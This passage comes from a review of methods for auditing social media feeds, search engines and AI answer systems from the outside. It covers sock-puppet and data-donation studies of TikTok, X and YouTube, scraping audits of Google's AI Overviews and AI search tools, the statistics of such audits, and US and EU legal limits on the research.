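| Watched videos on set topics for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had a large effect, and watching random videos for longer seemed to make a feed less personal. Set interests made almost no difference, perhaps because the chosen topics were so popular that a feed full of them would still consist of hit videos.

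The team then counted two videos as similar if they shared a hashtag or part of one. By this measure, only watching made the personalised accounts less similar to their controls. Similarity fell by 2.1% for accounts that watched random videos for longer and by 1.4% for accounts that watched by topic. Accounts that liked at random became more similar to their controls. Similarity among control accounts changed by no more than 0.4%, so the effect of watching is probably real. But it is small, and most scenarios ran only once, with a single pair of accounts.

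### Likes that TikTok may not have counted

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them. Mosnar and colleagues used this right to request TikTok's records of their bots. The watch histories almost exactly matched what the bots had done, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for non-bot accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

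TikTok's recommender may therefore never have taken many of the bots' likes and follows into account. If so, watching had more effect than following because TikTok used only the watching, and the comparison with the earlier audits is weak evidence of how TikTok treats someone who follows creators on a phone. The gap in TikTok's records also casts doubt on the finding that accounts that liked videos on set topics ended up with a larger share of those topics than accounts that watched them for longer. If TikTok ignored the likes, the accounts that liked videos were in effect controls, and the rise in their share was noise. If the rise was real, TikTok must have used likes that its records left out.

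Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, where this gap does not appear. Auditors can also reduce the risk of losing accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) checked its browser, location and language settings against bot detectors beforehand and lost only one account.

Some of the findings held up. Mosnar and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated selected scenarios with new accounts soon afterwards. About 36% of the videos shown to accounts with set topics matched those topics, within the 30–50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues reported. Where the results differ from those of earlier studies, nobody can tell whether TikTok's algorithm or its supply of videos changed, because the earlier teams did not publish the videos shown to their fake accounts.

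### Recording what real people receive

In a data donation, users request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study of donated TikTok histories by Zannettou and colleagues, which found that people leave most videos unfinished. In Mosnar and colleagues' default scenario, the fake accounts watched every video to the end, up to a limit of two minutes. Donated data show natural behaviour over long periods, but researchers cannot rerun the same period with one thing changed.

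A browser extension can record both what a platform shows a person and what the person does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used one to collect the top ten tweets from the ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The baseline was the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the baseline tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations.

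For each tweet, the participants also answered whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological feed's. The finding that Twitter amplified what users did not want therefore applies to political tweets, not to the whole feed. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore show people fewer opposing views.

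Audits of real users cannot show what the same person would have received with a different profile or history, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* points out. Recruitment also limits whom the results describe. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Still, Milli and colleagues note that a crowdsourced audit by Bouchaud and colleagues compared the same two kinds of feed and also found more emotional content in the ranked one.

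Real-user data can also help explain a puppet finding. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed Milli and colleagues' data after matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. As in several puppet audits, right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed. The gain disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or reposted it. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 participants' chronological feeds and in 179 of their ranked ones. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that Twitter amplified accounts for their agitating style and connection to Musk rather than for their political leaning.

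### The 2026 study of X and provocative content

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (PNAS, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's ranking with what its users say they value. They recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds. A language model trained on human labels scored each post for 19 basic values from a standard psychological scheme, such as tradition, caring and societal security.

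The researchers estimated how strongly each value in a post predicted whether X would promote the post from the Following feed into For You. They compared only posts from accounts a person already followed, so strangers' posts could not explain the result, unlike in the puppet study of X. They then calculated the rank correlation between each person's values and the values X promoted. This correlation ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two orders match perfectly.

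People's values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values X amplified. The correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X promoted posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts that expressed care for others.

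These figures seem to rest on one set of amplification estimates for the whole sample. If so, X may have ranked content the same way for both parties, and that ranking may have matched Republicans' values better.

Bonk (2026) reported the result for the technology site Engadget in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*. The headline refers to ragebait, but the study measured how well posts fitted people's values, and provocation is only the proposed explanation. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well, while those they replied to fitted much less well, with a correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. In code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranker gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object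 to, X treats the replies as interest, and it then shows them more such posts.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They say future work must test the mechanism causally.

Morosini and colleagues ran their AI agents on X in November 2024, only weeks later. The For You feed had an excess of toxic posts for left-leaning personas but not for right-leaning ones. Two studies with quite different methods therefore found that the ranked feed served left-leaning accounts worse, although one measured toxicity and the other measured conflict with a person's values. The agents could open replies but not write them, so writing replies cannot be the whole explanation.

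Other puppets on X resembled real users less. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes 120 accounts, 90 of which followed only media outlets and political figures or organisations, while the other 30 followed nobody. According to Yan and Wu's summary, X showed both left- and right-leaning accounts mostly content from their own side. Restricting whom the accounts followed kept other interests from affecting the comparison. But in a 2024 experiment, only 32% of the posts that real X users viewed were about politics or social issues, even though the recruiters had turned away people whose feeds contained almost no such posts. The political puppets therefore show how X treated users who were unusually focused on politics.

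Stated values are also an imperfect standard. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to promote, and the resulting feed order was uncorrelated with the platform's engagement ranking. But the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a news feed as a whole and traded trustworthiness against relevance. A survey that asks about one post at a time would miss such trade-offs.

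### Experiments on real people's feeds

Recordings cannot show how a feed affects its reader, because people with different feeds also differ in other ways. Randomly assigning feeds solves this problem, and platforms are best placed to do it. The experiment that Twitter's own researchers published in 2022 covered about two million users. Another team worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Clementson (2026) recounts in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. Such experiments combine real users with tight control, but outsiders can run them only if the company agrees.

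*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Working without the company gave the researchers less control over which feed people used, and about 15% of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time.

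The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was off, which helps explain why switching it off changed so little. It also means that any amplification figure measured against a chronological baseline may understate the ranker's total influence on long-standing users, because their chronological feed already includes posts from accounts that the ranker introduced. A new puppet avoids this problem as long as it does not use the platform's suggestions to choose which accounts to follow. Clementson adds that people learn from the ranking what to post, which changes the posts available to everyone, including puppets and users of the chronological feed.

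An extension can also rearrange a feed before its user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,256 X users over ten days in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. It then moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes lower in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer such posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group by the end, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs.

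This experiment tested a different ranking, so it cannot show how much X's own ranker promotes hostile posts. The extension worked only in desktop browsers. Piccardi and colleagues also had no access to X's full stock of posts, so when they added hostile posts to one person's feed, they took them from other participants' feeds.

### Letting users decide what to look for

In most of these designs, researchers choose which harm to measure, but a participatory audit lets users judge a system by their own standards. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops with 21 people, who compared two search rankers on a copy of Wikipedia. One ranker matched keywords, and the other was a neural model that took account of meaning. On a standard measure of how near the top relevant results appear, the neural ranker scored a perfect 1 for the query "famous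 doctor" and the keyword ranker scored 0.09.

The participants raised concerns that a relevance score would not capture, including who gets represented and how users could contest a ranking. But the researchers had tampered with one ranking, and the participants missed some of the manipulation because they had come to trust the system. Participatory audits can help decide what to measure, but they are a poor way to find hidden faults in a ranker that seems competent.

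### Bots that replay a real person's history

If a scripted puppet watches far-right videos on YouTube and then receives more of them, this is worrying only if YouTube recommends more than a real user would have watched anyway. Scripted puppets cannot show whether it does, because they have no preferences of their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took preferences from real people, using the desktop browsing records of a representative American panel.

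For each of 125 real users, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the order in which the user had watched them. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. The others followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. The researchers calculated:

preference = partisanship of the user's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

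Under all three rules, the real users watched more partisan videos than the bots that let YouTube choose. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the user's partisanship. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

Only 1.12% of the viewing histories in the panel were made up mostly of far-right videos, compared with about 66% for centrist ones. An audit whose puppets all imitate heavy viewers of extreme videos may describe those users accurately, but it provides little evidence about everyone else.

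Replay combines realistic histories with the control of a puppet audit, but both the realism and the control are limited. The bots repeat users' old choices and cannot react to new recommendations as those users would. The users' real paths may also include videos that YouTube recommended at the time, so the formula may count some of YouTube's earlier influence as user preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues can therefore show that following only recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' real paths, but not what these people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

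### What a puppet result supports

A fake-account finding is evidence of how a platform responded to particular behaviour at a particular time. The audit that ran AI agents on X found that in November 2024, left-leaning personas that often opened replies and rarely liked anything saw a larger share of toxic posts in the For You feed than in the Following feed. Applying this finding to Democrats in general requires evidence from real users, and Epstein and colleagues provide some of the evidence needed. X has since replaced its ranking system, so only a new audit could show whether the finding holds in late 2026. Findings about TikTok also need to specify whether the accounts used the website or the phone app, since a like on the website may not count the way a like on a phone does.

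## Systematic querying of search engines and AI answer systems

Auditors of search engines and AI answer systems can often run a scraping audit instead of maintaining a long-lived fake account. These systems respond mainly to a question, which the auditor can choose, whereas a feed depends on everything its user has done.

### How a scraping audit works

The auditor first needs queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, took trending searches from Google's public Trends site every day for 40 days to study AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its links. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, filtered a public log of 10.4 million Bing queries for questions about babies and pregnancy. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google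 Search*, collected social media posts that linked to a page of search results, and extracted 1.4 million distinct queries from the links. The team wanted to find unreliable pages, and earlier work had shown that such links can lead people to them.

Auditors usually run each search in a fresh browser without cookies or history, so that earlier searches don't affect it. They also fix the location and language. Hu and colleagues searched from a New York address and found no significant differences when they tried five locations. For other topics, location matters more. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, placed automated browsers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Results varied with location, more so for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict than for general ones such as "how to tie a tie". Because results also change over time, all the browsers sent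 the same query to an engine at the same time.

A program then has to find each item on the page. Google often changes the code of its results pages, so Xu and colleagues located each AI Overview by its icon and label. They then clicked "Show more" and copied the full text. Errors at this stage can be mistaken for findings. For example, Hu and colleagues found that the page code contained 157 AI Overviews that Google had hidden from users. A program that didn't check whether they were visible would have counted them as if they were.

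Many companies also offer a programming interface, or API, that lets software send queries without opening a web page. This is easier for auditors, but the results may differ from what users see. For that reason, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) used the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used APIs for Google and three AI search tools. Its figures for those four systems describe what developers receive, and only a side-by-side test could show whether ordinary users get the same results.

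Finally, the auditor repeats the searches to measure how much the results vary when the query stays the same. When Xu and colleagues compared the same query on different days, Google made the same choice about whether to show an AI Overview 96% of the time. When it showed one on both days, the cited pages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16. That is well below what Schulte and colleagues found for AI answers less than a day apart, but trending topics change quickly, so some of the extra turnover probably reflects real news.

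### Scoring a page of results

Auditors often score a source by its website, using published ratings of news sites. In the ratings that Xu and colleagues used, which run from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. A simple average of these ratings gives the tenth link as much weight as the first, although users may pay more attention to the top of the page. A rank-weighted score corrects for this:

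score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …), where wᵣ = ρʳ⁻¹

Here sᵣ is the rating of the source at rank r, and ρ sets how quickly attention falls. With ρ = 0.5, each link counts half as much as the one above it. An invented page with four links would work out like this:

| Rank | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
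| 4 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Total | | 1.875 | 1.438 |

The rank-weighted score is 1.438 ÷ 1.875, or 0.77, while the simple average is 0.60. If an AI answer on the same page cites sources that average 0.70, it scores higher than the links' simple average but lower than their rank-weighted score. If the first website had no rating, the auditor would have to use the other three, and the rank-weighted score would fall to 0.61.

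Suppose the auditor runs the search five times, and the links' weighted score minus the AI answer's score is 0.07, −0.01, 0.13, −0.09 and 0.05. The mean difference is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.084. The standard error is 0.084 ÷ √5, or 0.037, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.13. Because the interval includes zero, the auditor can't tell whether the links or the AI answer has the better sources.

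More repetitions would narrow that interval, but only for this one query. To compare systems over many queries, the auditor should average the runs for each query, then calculate the uncertainty across queries. Treating five runs of 100 queries as 500 independent queries would make the result look more certain than it is.

The choice of weights changed the result in the real audit too. The table shows Xu and colleagues' measurements of the average rating of the sources in AI Overviews minus the average rating of the links on the same page.

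| Links included | Overview minus links |
|---|---|
| First link only | −0.037 |
| First three | −0.017 |
| First ten | +0.034 |
| Whole page | +0.110 |
| Whole page, weighted with ρ = 0.5 | −0.016 |
| Whole page, weighted with ρ = 0.8 | +0.021 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but only the unweighted whole-page difference is large. On average, someone who reads just the first link would get a slightly better source there than in the AI Overview.

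The whole-page figure also depends on which websites have ratings. When Xu and colleagues kept only websites that a second set of ratings also covered, the Overviews' advantage fell below 0.01, even on the original ratings. The excluded websites probably included social media, since the links' average rose sharply without them. Sites where users post their own material supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the Overviews' citations. A single rating for all of Facebook or YouTube is a poor guide to a particular post or video, so Robertson and colleagues left both sites out of their averages.

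### Google's warnings about poor results

In 2022 Google announced a banner for searches where its systems lack high confidence in the overall quality of the results. The banner warns users that some results may not have reliable information on the topic. Robertson and colleagues used their 1.4 million queries to find out when the banner appeared.

They ran the full set in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of result pages carried a warning, but nearly all were relevance warnings, which meant that Google had not found a close match. The quality warning appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first wave, for 0.015% of queries in the second and for none in the third. The websites' average rating barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792, and many queries that had once triggered the quality warning still led to low-rated sites. Google had apparently stopped showing the warning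 around August 2024, which a single wave of searches could not have revealed.

Robertson and colleagues counted a results page as low quality if its websites had an average rating of 0.5 or less. In the first wave, 0.83% of pages met that definition, about 40 times as many as carried Google's warning. Google put the warning on only 0.45% of these low-quality pages, and only 18% of the pages with a warning met the definition. The two standards mostly picked out different pages, so the ratings alone are not enough to conclude that Google should have shown 40 times as many warnings.

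The team also trained a model to recognise pages like those with a quality warning. It flagged 58 times as many pages as Google in the first wave and 29 times as many in the second. In the training sample, one page in four carried the warning, compared with about one in 5,000 in the full set. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages, it would produce about 14,000 false alarms, close to the roughly 16,000 pages it flagged in the first wave.

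The evidence of inconsistency is stronger. In June 2024, before the warning disappeared, the team repeated the 301 queries 73 times, roughly every four hours. Of the 296 queries that returned results, 40 always triggered the warning, 166 never did and 90 sometimes did. The query "mrna prions", which consistently returned anti-vaccine material, triggered it in 56 of the 73 runs. The wording of the queries never changed, so it can't explain the variation. For 25 of the 90 queries, the team found a single page that was in the results whenever the warning appeared and absent whenever it didn't. The team found no such page for the other 65.

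Queries with an advanced search operator never triggered the warning. One was a search for "covid vaccine detox" restricted to naturalnews.com, a site with a rating of 0. About 1.5% of the queries contained an operator, so if these had triggered the warning at the overall rate, four or five would have done so in the first wave. Google may have reasoned that people who name a website have chosen it, but someone who follows a link to such a search from a social media post may not realise that the results come from one site.

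### What AI Overviews claim

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in the AI Overviews. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as lacking clear support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One Overview claimed that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon that does not enter orbit.

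Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The bigger uncertainty is that the audit skipped social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. More than half of the claims in the climate category appeared to lack support, mostly because weather pages had changed by the time the auditors' program read them. The rate also doesn't measure how many claims are false, because an unsupported claim may be true and a supported claim repeats any error in its source.

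Hu and colleagues looked for contradictions within a single results page. Google sometimes shows an AI Overview together with a featured snippet, which is a passage taken from one website. Annotators judged the two answers inconsistent on 32% of the 322 pages that had both. The answers gave mismatched numbers or time ranges on 19% of the pages and contradicted each other outright on 2%. In one example, they gave conflicting advice on whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese. When two answers contradict each other, an auditor without medical training can tell that at least one is wrong, but finding out which one takes expertise.

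The same audit found that 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets suggested consulting a health professional. Nobody has established which questions call for such advice, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so these percentages are not error rates.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the tone of a question affects the tone of Google's AI Overview. They wrote 157 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" For 118 of the questions, all three versions produced an AI Overview. Annotators labelled these 354 answers as mainly positive, neutral or negative. They found no statistically significant association between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer (p = 0.08).

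This is some evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a small one. The test also treated the 354 answers as independent, although they came in matched sets of three. A test that used the matching might have been more sensitive. The wording did affect how often Google displayed overviews and snippets. Overviews appeared for 87% of negative versions and 76% of positive ones, and snippets appeared for 48% of negative versions and 25% of neutral ones.

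### Whose questions the auditor asks

AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries in the baby-care audit and for 13.7% of the trending queries. The audits took place a year apart, but the choice of queries probably explains most of the difference. All the baby-care queries were full questions. Among the trending queries, more than half were about sport and only 7.6% were questions. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of those questions and 9.5% of the other queries, so the overall rate depends on q, the share of questions:

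overall rate = q × 64.7% + (1 − q) × 9.5%

The result is 13.7% with questions at 7.6% of searches, and would be 37% if they made up half. Outsiders seldom know what people ask, so they can't say which figure is closer to the typical user's experience.

Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in general terms in *P2NIA*. An auditor wants to know how a system treats its real population of inputs, D, but has to draw test inputs from an approximation, D′. The distance between the two, α, is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. They prove that for some populations and models, the auditor's estimate is wrong by exactly α.

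The theorem is about measures of fairness, but the same reasoning applies to a simple rate. Suppose questions make up 50% of real searches but 7.6% of the auditor's sample, and the two populations are otherwise alike. Then α is 0.42. If Overviews appeared for every question and no other searches, the auditor's estimate would be wrong by the full 42 percentage points. With the rates that Xu and colleagues observed, it would be wrong by 23 points.

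Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also give an example with real data, using a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditor wants to measure the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the model predicts to earn more than that. The true difference for Californians is 0.01, but when the auditor tests the model on people from another state, the estimate is off by about 0.13 on average. With data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model breaks a common rule that tolerates differences of up to 0.2.

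A larger sample does not remove this bias. Robertson and colleagues used one of the largest query sets in any search audit but acknowledge that it does not represent what people search for. They still multiplied their model's estimate of low-quality pages, 0.77%, by an assumed five billion Google searches a day and got 38.5 million such pages a day. The sample can't support that figure, because nobody outside Google knows how often people make searches like those in the posts.

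Sets of queries for AI answer systems have similar gaps. Allaham and Diakopoulos took questions on politics and health from a public collection of conversations with AI search engines. The only environmental questions in that collection were about the weather, so they took other environmental questions from a climate chatbot whose users were mostly in France.

Auditors can reduce the bias from an unrepresentative mix of queries by reporting each kind of query separately, so that others can reweight the results. Some findings also depend less on the mix. For example, the quality warning disappeared from a fixed set of 1.4 million queries, which would be informative even if those queries were unusual. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that companies release artificial records that imitate their real inputs and the model's answers without exposing anyone's data. This would give auditors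 a better population to test, if the company produced the records honestly.

### The pages an auditor cannot see

One of the queries in the warning audit was "vril lizards droning process", a reference to a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards. Google returned websites that supported the theory. It may have ranked them above better pages, or there may have been no better pages to rank. Researchers call a search a data void when the available results are scarce, unstable, or mostly unreliable or irrelevant. An auditor can't easily tell a data void from a bad ranker by looking at the results alone, because they don't show the pages that the engine evaluated but left out.

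The ordinary search results are a poor substitute for this candidate pool. In the audit of trending queries, about 30% of the websites that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of links. Some pages may also have been unavailable to AI Overviews, since publishers could exclude their pages during the audit, though only with settings that also affected ordinary search. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research in which reputable news sites blocked AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites did. An AI system may therefore cite a poor page because the publisher of a better one blocked access.

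The 157 hidden AI Overviews are a rare example of rejected material that outsiders could inspect. About 16% of them had little relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When a featured snippet was also present, 31% of the hidden Overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google seems to have held back worse answers. But these were finished answers, so outsiders cannot tell from them which pages Google passed over when writing them.

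### Putting the same questions to several engines

Auditors can learn more about which pages are available by sending the same queries to several engines. If one engine finds good sources for a query and another cites poor ones, good sources existed.

Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to each of four AI search engines and collected 26,266 distinct sources. They extracted text from 73% of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram flagged about 16% of these sources. The rate was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. All four engines received the same questions, so the amount of AI-generated text on the web can't by itself explain why the rate was so much higher for Copilot than for ChatGPT.

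These rates are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated sources cited and raised no false alarms, the true overall share would be about 23% (16% ÷ 0.69). But AI-generated text is not necessarily bad. The flagged sources included pages from a US government archive of medical papers, and the audit did not check the flagged pages for accuracy.

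Jin and colleagues measured source quality more directly. They sent 100 questions to 12 systems and had a language model rate the 3,996 resulting sources from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality and clear ownership. On a combined score out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast got 83.4. The other ten scored between 78 and 82, including Google's top five links, at 79.9.

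The order of those ten means little, because Jin and colleagues give no margins of error. On individual qualities, the language model's ratings differed from those of human graders by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average. One co-author is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. GPT-5's lead is larger, and it came from accuracy, neutrality and accountability; GPT-5 scored about the same as Google on relevance. It also overlapped least with the first five pages of Google results. Better-rated pages evidently existed for many of these questions, so a shortage of good pages probably does not fully explain Google's lower score.

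This kind of comparison only partly solves the problem of the unseen pool. An engine might do better because a publisher has licensed its pages to that engine or blocked the others. If an auditor picks the highest-scoring of 12 engines for each query, part of that engine's lead will also be due to chance. A fairer test would pick the winner from one set of runs and measure its lead in another.

An auditor who can connect a model to different search tools can separate the effect of the pages a tool supplies from the effect of the model's choice among them. Jin and colleagues did this with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model without step-by-step reasoning scored 70.1 with the search tool Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee's tool, so the pages supplied seem to have mattered. The reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee, which suggests that a stronger model can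 make up for a weaker tool. Without repeated runs, that 1.7-point gap could easily be noise.

If every engine does badly, the auditor can't tell whether the engines missed good sources or the web has none. The systems in Jin and colleagues' audit found the least relevant sources for questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer requires facts from more than one page. Suitable pages exist, because the questions are based on Wikipedia articles. But the audit gave full marks for relevance only to a page that answered the whole question, which few single pages could do for these questions. A better test would use questions with known sources, such as HotpotQA's, and check whether each engine finds all the pages needed for an answer.

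## Legal, platform and ethical limits on collecting outside evidence

Sock-puppet audits need fake accounts, and scraping audits need automated browsing. Platforms usually forbid both in their terms of service and block what they detect. The legal effect of those terms differs between the United States and the European Union.

### What a platform can withhold

A company's API is the permitted alternative to scraping, but the company decides what data it provides. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines*, note that an API may leave out what users experience or offer only aggregate figures. With an API that returns posts by keyword, auditors can collect what people wrote about an election but cannot tell which of those posts a feed showed to users, so it is little use for measuring amplification.

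Prices and quotas also limit what auditors can collect. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's free tier allowed at most 1,500 posts a month and that its commercial API cost up to $5,000. With 1,500 posts, an auditor could collect the top ten results for 150 search terms once, but could not repeat the searches to measure the noise floor.

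Account blocks can also bias an audit's results. If a platform bans the puppet accounts that like and follow the most, the remaining accounts will show how it treats less active users.

### What US courts have decided

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. If breaking a website's terms counted as either, many sock-puppet audits would be crimes. In March 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms does not violate the CFAA, at least for consumer websites.

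Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a journalism organisation sued the government in 2016. By 2020 only one claim remained, brought by the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job openings on hiring websites to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They argued that prosecuting them would violate their First Amendment right to free speech.

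Judge John Bates read the CFAA narrowly, concluded that the planned research was not a crime under it, and dismissed the case as moot. He therefore did not decide whether there is a constitutional right to audit. Bates reasoned that terms of service are too long, too changeable and too seldom read to give fair warning of a crime, and that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". In his reading, people access a site without authorization only when they bypass a barrier such as a password check. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass one, because they would log in with passwords they had created for their own test accounts.

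The opinion leaves several risks. Bates wrote that breaking terms of service might still have consequences in civil law. He did not decide whether auditors may use false or borrowed business credentials to enter restricted areas, or whether a cease-and-desist letter withdraws permission to visit a public site. He quoted an earlier decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, under which a person can violate the CFAA once permission "has been revoked explicitly". An auditor who continues after such a letter has a weaker legal position. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that *Sandvig* does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, though that case concerned a police officer's misuse of a database.

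A Ninth Circuit ruling from August 2026 may help auditors who work with volunteers. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an AI assistant that shopped in customers' password-protected accounts at their request. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, and in March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that, on the facts presented, the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website.

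By the same logic, a volunteer who runs an auditor's browser extension may be the one accessing the platform. The ruling supports sock-puppet audits less, because the auditor controls the account and no independent user has asked for help. ZwillGen suggests that how much control a developer has over an agent may matter in later cases, and notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

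Platforms have used those terms to sue researchers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts to study hate speech, and claimed that the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising revenue. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a district court dismissed the case in March 2024. X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 30 September 2026 but has not ruled. The Knight Institute and its allies argue that X is using a contract term to avoid the high standard of proof in defamation law.

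Commercial scrapers have also won in court. In 2024, judges in San Francisco ruled for the data company Bright Data against both Meta and X, and one warned of "information monopolies", according to the National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access*. These are trial-court decisions, so the CCDH appeal could change how courts treat scraping. Winning is also slow. X sued CCDH in 2023, and the appeal is still undecided.

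### What EU law gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services that reach about 45 million or more people a month in the EU, a tenth of the population. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Three of the DSA's provisions open these services to outside scrutiny.

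| Provision | Who gets access | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
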